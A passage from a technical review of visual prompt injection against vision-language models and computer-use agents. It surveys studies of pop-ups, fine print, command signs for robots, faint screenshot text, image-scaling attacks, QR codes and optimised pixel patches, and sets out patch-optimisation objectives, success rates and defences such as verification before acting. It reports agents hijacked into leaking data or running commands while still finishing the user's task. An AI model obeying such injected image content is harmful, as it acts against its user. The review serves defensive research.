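The 86% that Zhang and colleagues measured is far higher than the 4% to 25% that Dai and colleagues found, partly because the attacks had different goals. Zhang and colleagues counted any click on the pop-up, while Dai and colleagues required the agent to take a particular action on a particular element. The models also differed. Cao and colleagues add that the pop-up attack relied for its high success rate on information that an ordinary attacker would not have, and that the experiment stopped at the click. Since a click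 may be harmless or may start a download, the 86% is a better measure of how easily agents get distracted than of how much damage follows.

Attackers can also put instructions in fine print, such as terms of service and privacy notices. This text is readable, but hardly anyone reads it, while an agent processes every word on the page. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen et al., 2025) studied this placement and five other attacks, using six agents, 234 malicious web pages and 39 human participants. The agents were highly vulnerable, especially when the attacker's text fitted its surroundings. People also fell for many of the attacks.

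That last result makes it harder to separate text a person would notice from text a person would miss. Whether someone notices a sentence depends on its contrast, size and position, and on what the reader is doing. Requiring the user to approve each step helps only if the user pays attention to the part of the page that matters.

### Signs that command robots

Injected instructions can also come from physical signs that a robot's camera sees. In *CHAI* (2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", Burbano and colleagues showed signs with written commands to systems controlled by vision-language models. They tested the attack on emergency drone landing, driving and aerial object tracking, and on a small real vehicle. The attacker had no access to the robot's software and relied on the model acting on the sign's text. They used a search process to choose the wording, so the results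 apply to signs with optimized wording rather than to any written command.

Plain signs may be much less effective. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) studied VLM-based agents, including in driving, and found that they routinely ignored simple visual cues and followed the user's typed instruction. The researchers then strengthened the signs with phrasing borrowed from text-based prompt injection and, separately, with optimised noise. Testing an agent only with simple signs could therefore make it look safer than it is.

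A desktop agent can reasonably treat every command from a stranger as a suggestion at best, but a robot such as a driving system can't. It ought to obey stop signs, temporary diversions and a road worker's handwritten board, which are all instructions from people other than its user. It therefore needs some way to tell which signs have authority. People judge this from context, such as where the sign stands and whether it makes sense for the road, and they sometimes get it wrong.

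The damage is also harder to contain. A developer can require a desktop agent to get confirmation before making a payment, but traffic moves too fast for a vehicle to wait for confirmation.

### Do models obey an image as readily as typed text?

Much of the worry about images rests on the idea that developers trained models to resist typed attacks but neglected pictures of text. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared the two by giving four VLMs 1,000 harmful requests, both as typed text and as pictures of the same words. The figures for pictures are each model's best across a range of text sizes.

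| Model | Typed | Picture of text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |

Pictures worked no better than typed prompts on any of the four models, and much worse on GPT-4o and Claude. Part of GPT-4o's gap comes from the choice of attack prompts. Of the 1,000 prompts, 229 came from GCG, a method that optimises strings of characters against a language model's text input. GPT-4o complied with 76.4% of these when they were typed and 4.9% when they were shown as pictures. They account for about half of all successful typed attacks on GPT-4o, and it isn't surprising that strings optimised for text input rarely work as pictures. Without them, GPT-4o's rates would be about 23% for typed prompts and 8% for pictures, which is still a clear difference.

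The attacks also succeeded less often when the words were hard to read. Heavy blur reduced the success rate to 0.7% against Claude, but the attacks still succeeded in 26.7% of cases against Mistral. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that a picture was more effective when an independent model represented it similarly to the typed words. Across text sizes, the distance between the two representations correlated with attack success at −0.71 to −0.93, but this may largely reflect how legible the words were.

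The experiment used jailbreaks, and the prompt explicitly told the model to follow the instructions in the picture. An agent that comes across a stranger's text is not told to follow it. The agent also has its own task, which may compete with the stranger's text or make it seem plausible, as with the email replies in VPI-Bench. The study counts against the general claim that models are more easily misled by images than by text. It does not show how they would treat the same third-party instruction as text and as an image, and that comparison would be worth running on agents.

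### Text the model reads and the user does not

Hiding text from people usually makes it harder for the model to read too. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues tested this trade-off in *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), using everyday photographs and GPT-4-turbo, an older model. Conspicuous text made the model output the attacker's phrase in 73% to 100% of trials, depending on which of twelve wordings they used. When the text was hard for people to see, the most successful configuration reached 64%.

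Even the lower figure probably overstates the threat to agents. The model received only the photograph, so no user request competed with the hidden text. The attack also only had to make the model output a fixed phrase, not take an action on a computer.

Evidence from actual products comes from security researchers, who typically show that an attack works on a named product, report it to the vendor and publish their findings. These demonstrations prove that the whole attack can work, from image to stolen data, which few academic benchmarks do. They do not give a success rate, because the researchers are not obliged to report how many attempts failed.

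#### Faint text in a browser screenshot

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that users can ask about a screenshot of a page. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that text too faint for a person to notice could make the assistant use its browser tools on the attacker's behalf. The attack started only when the user took a screenshot. Both researchers work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but they published a demonstration that others could examine.

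They could not tell how the assistant read the text because Comet's code is not public, but they suspected that a separate text-recognition program extracted the words and passed them to the language model with the user's question. If so, the attack was an ordinary text injection delivered through an image, and Perplexity could check the extracted text before the model received it.

Chaikin and Sahib also reported that another AI browser, Fellou, was vulnerable to visible instructions. When a user asked Fellou to go to a website, the browser sent the page's visible content to its language model, and instructions on the page could override the user's. Fellou had shown some resistance to hidden instructions, but this did not protect it from visible ones.

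Brave reported the screenshot flaw to Perplexity on October 1, 2025 and published the details on October 21. Neither Brave's post nor PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports a fix for it. The PPC Land article quotes a Perplexity spokesperson saying "This vulnerability is fixed", but the spokesperson was referring to a different flaw, which Brave disclosed in August. On October 22, Perplexity's security team wrote that malicious prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry".

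#### Text that appears after resizing

Resizing an image for the model can change what the image shows. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025) demonstrated images that look harmless at full size but display an instruction once resized. The security firm's main demonstration used the Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. A user uploaded a picture, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address without asking for confirmation.

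The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image while the model processed a smaller version, so even a careful user would not have seen what the model received.

The theft in the calendar demonstration depended on two weaknesses. The user didn't see the instruction because it appeared only after the image was resized, and the assistant could act without approval. Trail of Bits had connected the Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links apps, using a configuration that automatically approved every action.

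Google and Trail of Bits disagree about how much that matters. According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a summary of press coverage, Google acknowledged the research but did not consider it a vulnerability in the default, secure configuration, because the attack required users to override safety settings. Trail of Bits describes the automatic approval as the default for the Zapier connection. Both accounts can be true, because Google is describing its product without Zapier. Its safe defaults do not protect a user who has added Zapier with the standard setup.

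Google's reply addresses the stolen calendar data but not the resizing. Trail of Bits recommends that software limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least show users the image the model will receive. It considers explicit confirmation before sensitive actions the strongest protection, because this would also work against attacks that don't involve resizing.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 300 fixed images containing hidden text whose legibility depends on the viewing scale. Testing models on the same images could eventually produce success rates that can be compared between models, which the product demonstrations don't provide.

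#### The disclosures of July 2026

Reports of such attacks also cover models far more recent than those in most of the academic studies. In July 2026, IT-Online reported that the security company DeepKeep had found a way to hide instructions in images, which it named InkJect. According to DeepKeep, InkJect causes OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 to carry out unauthorised actions with no sign to the user. But this list shows only that the attack worked on each model at some point, and DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the problem.

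The same month, Sood (2026) reported in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG*, an article on the technology site Digital Trends, that a harmless-looking PNG could trick AI coding assistants into exposing sensitive data. Coding assistants are an attractive target because they routinely open files that other people wrote and often have access to passwords and keys on the same machine. Developers who review a stranger's code line by line may also not think to check the images included with it.

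The two outlets report no fix for either attack, and neither disclosure includes a success rate. Anthropic published figures for its Chrome extension in August 2025, and PPC Land repeats them. In 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, deliberate attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safety measures and 11.2% with them. Those tests covered prompt injection in general, so they don't measure image-based attacks separately, and they predate the models DeepKeep named.

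### QR codes

A QR code stores text, often a web address, as a grid of black and white cells. To read it, software must find the corners of the grid, determine the colour of each cell, undo a masking pattern, correct errors and convert the result into characters. Ordinary decoding programs do this almost instantly.

For a VLM, decoding a QR code is quite different from reading print. Models learn what words look like from enormous numbers of captioned images, and they can still recognise a slightly blurred letter from its shape. The cells of a QR code have no such familiar shapes, and their meaning depends on their exact positions. The smallest standard code has 21 × 21 = 441 cells. If it fills an 84 by 84 pixel region, which covers nine image tokens in current Claude models, each token must preserve 49 cells. The model would then have to unmask the data and correct errors internally. A model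 can recognise a QR code without doing any of this, so correctly reporting that one is present does not show that it can read it.

Public experiments have not established whether current VLMs can decode QR codes unaided. Even fewer experiments have tested QR codes on agents, and VPI-Bench and both MIRAGE studies delivered their instructions by other means. Success rates for visible text therefore should not be applied to QR codes.

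An agent with a command line can run a program to decode a QR code, and some agents may have a scanning tool. The model then receives the hidden text as tool output, which makes the attack an ordinary text injection. The developer can inspect the decoded text before passing it to the model. If the code contains a link and the agent opens it, the instruction may be on the linked web page, which the attacker can change after the code has been printed.

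Under a broad definition, all of these are visual prompt injections, because each starts with a third party's image. A narrower definition would include only the case in which the VLM itself extracts the instruction from the pixels. The broad definition is more useful for describing what an attacker can do. The narrow one is more useful for deciding where to put a defence, because a filter on decoded text would not protect a model that reads the code directly, and training the vision encoder would not protect an agent that runs a decoding program.

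If the user asks the agent to open the menu behind a restaurant's QR code, scanning is part of the task and only the content can be malicious. But an agent that scans a code it happens to see during an unrelated task has already departed from that task before it reads the attacker's text. Some pictures resemble QR codes but contain no decodable message. They belong with optimised perturbations, because they work only when someone has optimised their pattern against a model.

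## Optimised perturbations confined to one region of the screen

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixel values, found by optimisation, that alters a model's output. The altered image may look normal to a person, and a text filter can't detect the attack because the image contains no words. An attacker targeting an agent has to fit the perturbation into one region of the screen and usually wants the model to output a particular action.

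### How a pattern without words can produce chosen text

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights to work out whether raising or lowering each pixel value slightly would make a chosen output more likely. The attacker makes all these small changes, recalculates and repeats. The resulting pattern doesn't have to look like anything to a person.

Small changes add up because there are so many of them. A picture of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values. Suppose that small changes to 100,000 of these values each raise the score of the attacker's token by 0.0001, for a total of 10 points. Because the model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, the token becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to other tokens. If the same 100,000 changes went in random directions, most would cancel out, and the typical effect would be about 0.03 points.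 In a real model the effects don't simply add up, but the calculation shows why random noise of the same strength usually does very little.

An action takes many tokens, and the attacker may need every one of them to be right. If each token has a probability of 95%, the model outputs the whole of a 33-token program only 18% of the time, and a 52-token program 7% of the time. The attacker therefore has to make each token almost certain. At 99.9% per token, the model would output the two programs 97% and 95% of the time.

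Both Aichberger and colleagues and Liu and colleagues state the attacker's objective in roughly this form:

minimise over δ: the average over (p, s) of −log P(y | p, r(s + δ))

Here y is the attacker's chosen text, p is the text the model receives, including the user's request, s is the screenshot and r is the resizing step. The perturbation δ must be zero outside the attacker's region and can change each pixel value only by a limited amount. −log P is small when the chosen text is likely. Averaging over a single request and screenshot produces a patch for that one case, while averaging over many produces a universal patch, which is more likely to work in situations the attacker did not foresee.

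### What stands between the pattern and the action

An attacker can place the pattern only in the space that a website or file allows, and must use whole-number colour values so that a screen can display it. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which can destroy a finely tuned pattern, and a screen parser may draw its numbered boxes over it. The model's output must also fit the action parser's format.

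Written instructions avoid most of these problems because a model can read a sentence at many sizes and in many positions, and can work out the right action format. An optimised pattern could in principle also steer the agent towards a goal and leave the details to the model, but Aichberger and colleagues found that such attacks often failed because the compromised agent could not write the necessary program. They therefore designed each patch to make the agent output the complete program.

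They called these malicious image patches. Each one covered about one seventh of the screenshot, far larger than the small squares that can in principle influence a model. A current Claude model uses 2,691 image tokens for a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels, so one seventh would be about 384 tokens. The patches in AgentHijack measured 700 by 500 pixels, or 17% of a screen that size, and Dai and colleagues' advertising pictures took up about a tenth of the screenshot. The success rates of these attacks are therefore weak evidence of how well a patch the size of an icon would work.

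### Malicious image patches

Aichberger and colleagues ran their experiments in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft environment for testing agents, with open Llama 3.2 Vision models. They placed the patch in the desktop background or in a post on the social network Bluesky. One target program filled the computer's memory and the other opened a website. They trained the universal patches on 12 user requests and 12 screenshots per setting, and tested them on 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots.

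An attempt counted as successful only if the model's output matched the target program exactly. The ranges below cover both target programs and the lowest and highest settings for temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. They also cover both placements, except in the last row, which covers only the social media post.

| Patch and test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Single-case patch, same request and screen | 1.00 |
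| Single-case patch, new requests, same screen | 0.31–1.00 |
| Single-case patch, same request, new screens | 0.00 |
| Universal patch, requests and screens from training | 0.90–1.00 |
| Universal patch, new requests and screens | 0.75–1.00 |
| Universal patch, new requests and screens, different screen parser | 0.24–0.98 |
| Universal patch, reached several steps into a task, new screens | 0.38–0.67 |

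The single-case patches failed completely on new screens, even though only their surroundings had changed, such as the positions of the desktop icons. An attacker can't know how someone else has arranged their icons, so a single-case patch would be of little use outside the laboratory.

Universal patches largely solved the problem of working on new screens, but those screens varied only in limited ways. The researchers assumed that no icon would cover the patch and that the attacker's post would be the first in the feed. Their results show that a patch can work when its surroundings change, but they are weaker evidence that it would work halfway down a page or in a smaller window.

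The lower rates in the last row are probably closer to those in ordinary use. In that test, the user asked for a summary of the latest posts, and the agent had to open a browser and find the site before it could see the patch. By then its input included a record of its earlier steps, which would have differed from the text used in training.

The biggest limitation was transfer to models outside the training set. Aichberger and colleagues trained one patch on three Llama models together, and it worked more than nine times out of ten on those models. It failed on a fourth, the 90-billion-parameter base model, although it made the target program slightly more likely. The fourth model was very similar to two of the training models, which were its own instruction-tuned version and a smaller base model. They note that Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier reported the same kind of failure for images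 meant to jailbreak VLMs.

They argue that the threat is serious anyway, because if agents had hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of systems. The arithmetic is correct, but a patch that works only on certain models can affect only people who run agents on those models. If it never works on a popular closed model, that model's users should be left out of the calculation.

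The researchers also suggest that a hijacked agent could share the post containing the patch, so that the attack would spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. This is plausible for agents that use the same vulnerable model, but neither of the two target programs in the experiments shared the post.

### How many attacks reach the machine

An output that exactly matches the target program should get past the action parser, but the program may still not do what the attacker wanted. In AgentHijack, Liu and colleagues also checked whether it did. They tested each model on 120 cases, which combined 15 malicious goals, two websites and four harmless user tasks. The goals included copying a private key, changing a configuration file and stopping a service.

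Over all 600 cases, success fell from 84.5% for the target text to 47.0% for the parsed action and 20.3% for the intended change to the computer. If each stage is a subset of the one before, 44% of the cases with the target text never produced the right action, and 57% of the parsed actions never had the intended effect. The models lost attacks at very different points:

| Model behind the agent | Target text but no parsed action | Parsed action but no effect |
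|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 25% | 16% |
| Aguvis-7B | 40% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39% | 67% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 37% | 87% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 75% | 100% |
| All | 44% | 57% |

It is not entirely clear what the first loss, from 84.5% to 47.0%, measures. Liu and colleagues describe the 84.5% target-text figure as an offline measurement in one part of the paper but list it among the results of live runs elsewhere. Their account of the failures fits the offline reading better, since it describes cases that produced the target text in offline checks but only stray clicks in the live run. If the figure is offline, part of the drop happened before the action parser was involved, because a browser had rendered, cropped or compressed the patch differently.

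The remaining failures had more to do with the agents' abilities. Aguvis often produced malformed fragments of commands. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page without acting, and the Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task.

In some of the successful attacks, the agent opened a terminal, ran the attacker's command and then finished the user's task. A user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed the attack, and tests that treat a completed task as a sign of safety would also miss it.

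The attacker had other advantages besides access to the weights. The researchers trained and tested the patches on the same two page designs. All four harmless tasks also required the agent to open a terminal, which was the first step of every attack. An agent that is booking a hotel has no reason to open a terminal, and might be harder to push into running a command.

#### The position control

Liu and colleagues also tested the patch in different positions. At the position used in training, it produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials. At eight other positions around the original, with 12 trials at each, it failed in all 96.

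The likely explanation is how the encoder divides the image into squares. Moving a patch changes the position the model associates with each part of it, and usually also changes which pixels fall into the same square. A pattern optimised for particular squares may not have the same effect after such a shift, whereas a written word is still the same word.

This fragility would matter a lot on real websites, where people scroll, resize windows and see different advertisements. The 20.3% figure applies only when the picture appears exactly where the attacker expected. But the researchers had trained each patch for a fixed position, so the control doesn't prove that every optimised pattern is this sensitive. The control also measured only the target text. In other tests, random patches did not reliably produce the target text and harmless pictures did not trigger the attack, so the effect came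 from the optimised pattern rather than from adding a picture.

### Disrupting an answer and injecting one

A prompt injection succeeds only if the model follows the attacker's instruction, but many studies of adversarial images count any change in the model's answer as a success, even if the new answer is nonsense. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, scored changed answers and successful injections separately. They made perturbations for seven target phrases, added them to seven pictures and asked four small open models ordinary questions about the altered pictures. Each perturbation covered the whole picture. They compared 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the clean picture and one to the altered picture.

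The wording of the answer changed noticeably in 66.4% of pairs, and the meaning changed substantially in 46.6%, as judged by a language model. In only 50 pairs (0.756%), the answer to the altered picture contained something related to the attacker's phrase that the answer to the clean picture did not, and only two pairs contained the phrase itself.

Three of the four models behind the 66.4% average changed their wording in at least 98.6% of pairs, while the fourth, BLIP-2, did not change it in any of its 2,205. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 may filter out the perturbation because it shrinks the picture more than the other models do and compresses it into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model. This is one of three possible explanations they offer, and they did not run the experiment that would help distinguish between them.

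Models more often produced text related to the attacker's phrase than the phrase itself. For a scanned shipping bill, the phrase was a request for a card number, but one model described account and bank details that were not on the bill. The perturbation had apparently shifted the answer towards payments without making the model produce the request. Such an answer might mislead a user, but it would not make an agent carry out a command.

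These rates are lower than the perfect scores of some malicious image patches, probably because the researchers made the images differently. Liu and Lao first optimised an image for the target phrase, then used a separate, ready-made network to convert it into faint noise on an ordinary photograph. They think the conversion lost much of the phrase. Aichberger and colleagues optimised the final pixels directly. Their results show that exact injection is achievable with full access to the model, and the low rates in *VisInject* do not contradict this. *VisInject* does show that a high rate of changed answers is poor evidence of injection.

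A test on a closed model shows a similar gap. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that its altered images fooled Claude 3.5 in 67% of cases but produced the attacker's chosen result in only 26%. An earlier method scored 52% and 7%. The newer method produced the attacker's chosen result almost four times as often, but the two methods look fairly close if only the first figures are compared.

#### Changing the question the model answers

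The attacker can also aim for something between a changed description and an exact program. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CrossMPI, an attack that tries to make a model answer a different question from the one the user asked. It changes only the picture, but the model is supposed to respond as if it had received both the attacker's question and the attacker's picture.

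Across six open models and three sets of images, CrossMPI succeeded 66.36% of the time on models other than the one used to make the perturbation. Transfer varied widely between models, with success rates as high as 96% on BLIP-2 but only 13% to 29% on Qwen2.5-VL, the most modern of the six. The Qwen2.5-VL rates depended on making the perturbation with Qwen2-VL, its previous version. On one set of images, perturbations made with less closely related models succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL only 9% to 11% of the time. The 66.36% average also uses the best source model for each target, which an attacker might not know in advance.

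Some of the successes may occur because the model misidentifies what is in the image while still answering the user's original question. For example, it may give the attacker's answer because it detects a cat that isn't there. On one set of images, an earlier attack that only makes the picture resemble a target image to an encoder reached 56% on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 29% for CrossMPI.

Yang and colleagues attacked the network's middle layers, where they found that information from the picture and the question came together, and concentrated the changes on the most relevant parts of the picture. The choice of layer made little difference. On one target model, the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time with the middle layers, 89.2% with early layers and 87.3% with the final ones.

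A defence that combines the model's answers to several randomly masked copies of the picture cut the attack's success rate below 10% on all five models in that test. An attack designed with knowledge of this defence might do better. The experiments also gave the attacker the whole picture and the exact wording of the user's question, and someone who posts an image and waits for an agent to come across it has neither.

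#### A picture that helps written instructions

Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, tested their CrossInject attack, in which the attacker alters the picture, adds text to the user's command and plants an instruction in a document or web page that the agent reads. The owner of one advertising slot could not do all of this, so the overall success rates, which reached 97%, do not apply to attacks through a screen region.

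In one set of tests, removing the visual perturbation lowered the attack's success rate by 6 to 28 percentage points, and random noise worked no better than leaving the picture unchanged. An image-only attack, run for comparison, never succeeded. A perturbation that can't carry an instruction by itself may therefore still make a written instruction more effective, perhaps by making that instruction seem relevant to the scene.

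The researchers also put an optimised patch on a stop sign in front of a small vehicle. When they gave the vehicle the malicious instruction directly as a user command, it ignored the sign in 4 of 10 runs. With the full attack, including the patch and the optimised text, it ignored the sign in 9 of 10. If the two attacks were equally effective, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 6% of such experiments. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the patch from that of the optimised text.

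### When a wrong choice is enough

A merchant who wants to sell an expensive coffee machine only needs an agent to click on the wrong product, not to output a 50-token program. Qian and Kang (2026) tested this kind of attack in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* with 200 imitation shopping pages, each showing one expensive and one cheap item. The user asked for the cheap one. The attacker could change only the picture of the expensive item, by amounts too small for people to notice.

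The table shows how often, in per cent, the agent or model chose the expensive item. The attacker had the weights of the model behind Mobile-Agent-v2, an open phone agent. The other three rows show transfer attacks, which were made on open models and then tried on closed ones.

| Agent or model | No attack | Promotional label | Pop-up | Optimised picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 4 | 32 | 45 | 82 |
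| GPT-4o | 2 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 15 | 20 | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 13 | 18 | 35 |

A second white-box test, on the agent AppAgent, gave 79%. The transfer rates were only 9% to 13% when one open model was used to make the picture, and rose to the 35% to 41% in the table when more than one was used.

This result does not necessarily contradict the failure of malicious image patches on an unseen model. Those patches needed the model to produce an exact program, which disruption alone would not do by chance. Here the model only had to choose the more expensive of two products, and a model that ignored the prices and chose at random would do so half the time. Disruption alone could therefore explain the transfer rate of 35% to 41%. The disruption would have to come from the optimised pattern, since random noise raised the rate on Mobile-Agent-v2 only from 4% to 7%.

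The agents' explanations partly fit this reading. Qian and Kang examined the agent's reasoning in successful attacks and found that it ignored the price in 30% of them and attributed a neighbouring item's price to the product in 25%. In the other 45%, it acknowledged the high price but still described the item as good value. Qian and Kang rightly treat these explanations as weak evidence, because a model's stated reasons may not be the cause of its choice.

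The setting was also simplified. Each test was a single choice on one screenshot, and the attacker knew the page layout while making the picture. A real merchant doesn't decide which products appear next to their own or where on the page each one appears. The attack was designed for CLIP-type encoders, and in a preliminary check its success rate fell from 82% to between 39% and 52% with other encoders.

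#### The cost of checking the price

Qian and Kang tested several defences on Mobile-Agent-v2. The strongest used a separate step to verify that the chosen item met the user's conditions before the agent could act.

| Defence | Attack success | Correct choice without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| JPEG compression | 72% | 94% |
| Blurring | 68% | 92% |
| More robust encoder (Robust-CLIP) | 58% | 93% |
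| Training against adversarial images (AdPO) | 53% | 95% |
| Verification before acting | 12% | 88% |
| Verification and Robust-CLIP | 9% | 87% |

Compressing or blurring the picture did relatively little to stop the attack. Verification worked much better, probably because it compares two numbers and does not depend on recognising the altered picture. The price on the page is still correct, but Qian and Kang point out that an attacker could respond by targeting the program that reads it.

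The protection is not free. With the strongest defence, the agent made the wrong choice on 13% of ordinary pages instead of 4%. If every mistake cost the same, the defence would reduce the total number of mistakes only if more than about 11% of pages contained an attack:

4 + 78q = 13 − 4q, so q = 9 / 82 ≈ 0.11

Here q is the share of pages with an attack, and the two sides give the percentage of mistakes without and with the defence. Few shoppers would meet attacks that often. But some mistakes are worse than others. If the check only stops a valid purchase and asks the user to confirm it, the user loses a few seconds, which is better than paying for the wrong machine. The case for verification is therefore stronger for expensive purchases than for routine clicks.

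### What the results imply for closed models

The attacks that made agents output exact commands all used the target model's weights. To attack a closed model, an attacker would have to optimise the image on another model and rely on it transferring. The failed transfer between closely related Llama models suggests this would be difficult. Liu and Lao gave GPT-4o one of the few images that had produced their exact target phrase. Its reply mentioned distortion in the picture, described the original contents correctly and did not include the phrase, but a single trial is weak evidence.

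Recent closed models are still vulnerable to optimised pixels, however. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested an attack on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model was tested on 1,000 pairs of images, in which the attacker alters one image so that the model responds to it as if it were the other. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with about 45% for the strongest earlier method. The improvement was largest on the GPT-5.6 models and much smaller on Claude (7 percentage points) and Gemini (10 percentage points).

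*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, described an altered picture of a panda as a dog and one of a pizza as elephants. The researchers submitted the pictures through the companies' ordinary web interfaces, so the perturbations still worked after whatever processing those products applied.

Newer models also seem to resist a given attack better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models in a test where the models had to judge whether a picture and its caption matched after both had been altered. Attacks have also improved, so the overall risk is not necessarily falling.

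The 66.7% is not the chance of hijacking a current agent. A perturbation can mislead a model about what a picture shows just by moving the answer towards a general subject. An attack on an agent may also have to work from one part of a busy screenshot, override the user's request and produce a valid action, and each extra requirement makes success less likely. In AgentHijack, about three quarters of the attacks that produced the target text failed to achieve the final effect, even with access to the target's weights and a fixed position. These figures can't simply be multiplied together, because they come from different models and tasks.

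For closed models, then, the more plausible danger is a bad decision based on a misperceived picture, as in the shopping study. That study's transfer figures come from models that are now old, and the newer image tests did not include choosing between products. But the attacks are similar in that both change how a model perceives a picture without needing exact text. An agent that compares products, sorts photographs or approves documents could do harm in this way without running a command.

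Agents built on open models are more exposed because the weights are public. Many companies fine-tune an open model before deploying it, which may give them some accidental protection. The universal patch worked on the instruction-tuned version of Llama's 90-billion-parameter model and failed on the base version, so differences in training alone can apparently make an attack fail. But this result comes from one patch and one pair of models, and a company that changes the public weights only lightly may not get the same protection.

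## What it means to say where visual meaning is located in a model

Attacks such as CrossMPI already aim at particular layers of a model because of the information those layers hold. But a statement that a model represents something "in" a particular place can mean any of three things:

- The output depends on certain regions of the image.
- Certain image tokens hold information about an object.
- Certain components of the network, such as attention heads, carry a kind of information.

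Spatial localisation is knowledge of the relevant regions or image tokens. Component localisation is knowledge of the relevant parts of the network.

### One invoice, three claims

Suppose a screenshot shows an invoice with a small "overdue" stamp in one corner, and the user asks whether the bill is late. In the simplest case, covering the stamp changes the answer, the stamp's image tokens encode the word, and a known set of attention heads moves that information to the position where the model generates its answer. Each of these three claims can be true without the others.

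The answer may depend on the stamp even if the stamp's own image tokens don't hold the word, because the encoder may have moved it into the tokens for the blank margin. Covering the stamp on the screen would then change the answer, but removing its tokens after the encoder would not. If hundreds of attention heads helped retrieve the word, no particular set would stand out.

If the user asks for the supplier's name instead, the stamp's tokens may still encode the word "overdue", but the answer doesn't depend on it and no attention head needs to retrieve it.

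A model may have attention heads that fetch printed words from anywhere in an image. These heads are part of the model whatever image it receives, so identifying them doesn't reveal where the important word is on a particular screen or whether the answer depends on it. Finding an injected instruction on that screen therefore requires spatial localisation, while changing how the model treats all printed text requires component localisation.

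### Why high attention is weak evidence

An attention map colours each part of an image according to the weight that attention heads give its tokens. Such maps are cheap to make, and it is tempting to treat them as a record of where the model looked. The formula for a head's output shows why this can go wrong:

output for token i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that token i gives to token j, and vⱼ is the content vector the head takes from token j. An image token with a weight of 0.6 and a content vector of length 0.01 contributes 0.006. A token with a weight of 0.05 and a content vector of length 1 contributes 0.05, about eight times as much, but would hardly show up on the attention map.

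Models have some tokens that receive high attention weight but carry little content, which researchers call attention sinks. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that a few image tokens drew high attention whichever word the model was processing, and that removing them did not noticeably hurt performance. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for sinks in ten open models. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were divided equally. In seven of the models, sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of all attention to the image at the layer where they were strongest.

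Zhang and colleagues then edited these tokens so that they kept their content but no longer attracted attention. In four of the seven models, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The attention maps changed far more. Before the edit, the image token with the most attention almost never lay on the object the question was about, but afterwards it did in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. Forcing the freed attention back onto the image raised the attention on that object by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy still did not improve.

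The other three models belong to the Gemma-4 family, whose sinks hold ordinary amounts of content that the models do use. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also found useful content in some sinks. In LLaVA, typically three to five image tokens per picture came out of the encoder with unusually large vectors and held a coarse summary of the whole scene. Models that received only these tokens did well on questions about the scene as a whole, while removing them improved answers about local details. The map alone therefore can't show whether a bright spot on the background means nothing or marks information about the whole picture stored away from its source.

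The debate began with text models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reported that the highest weights often had little effect on the decision, although they tended to matter more than low ones. A well-known reply objected that the alternative weights did not perform as reliably as the learned weights. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that nobody had proved attention was useless as an explanation.

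Attention to image tokens carries some information about which tokens affect the answer. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.70 in LLaVA 1.5 7B between the attention an image token received and its measured contribution to the answer. An attention map is a reasonable way to find candidate tokens, but researchers then have to change the model or its input to learn which ones affect the answer.

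### Information that is present but unused

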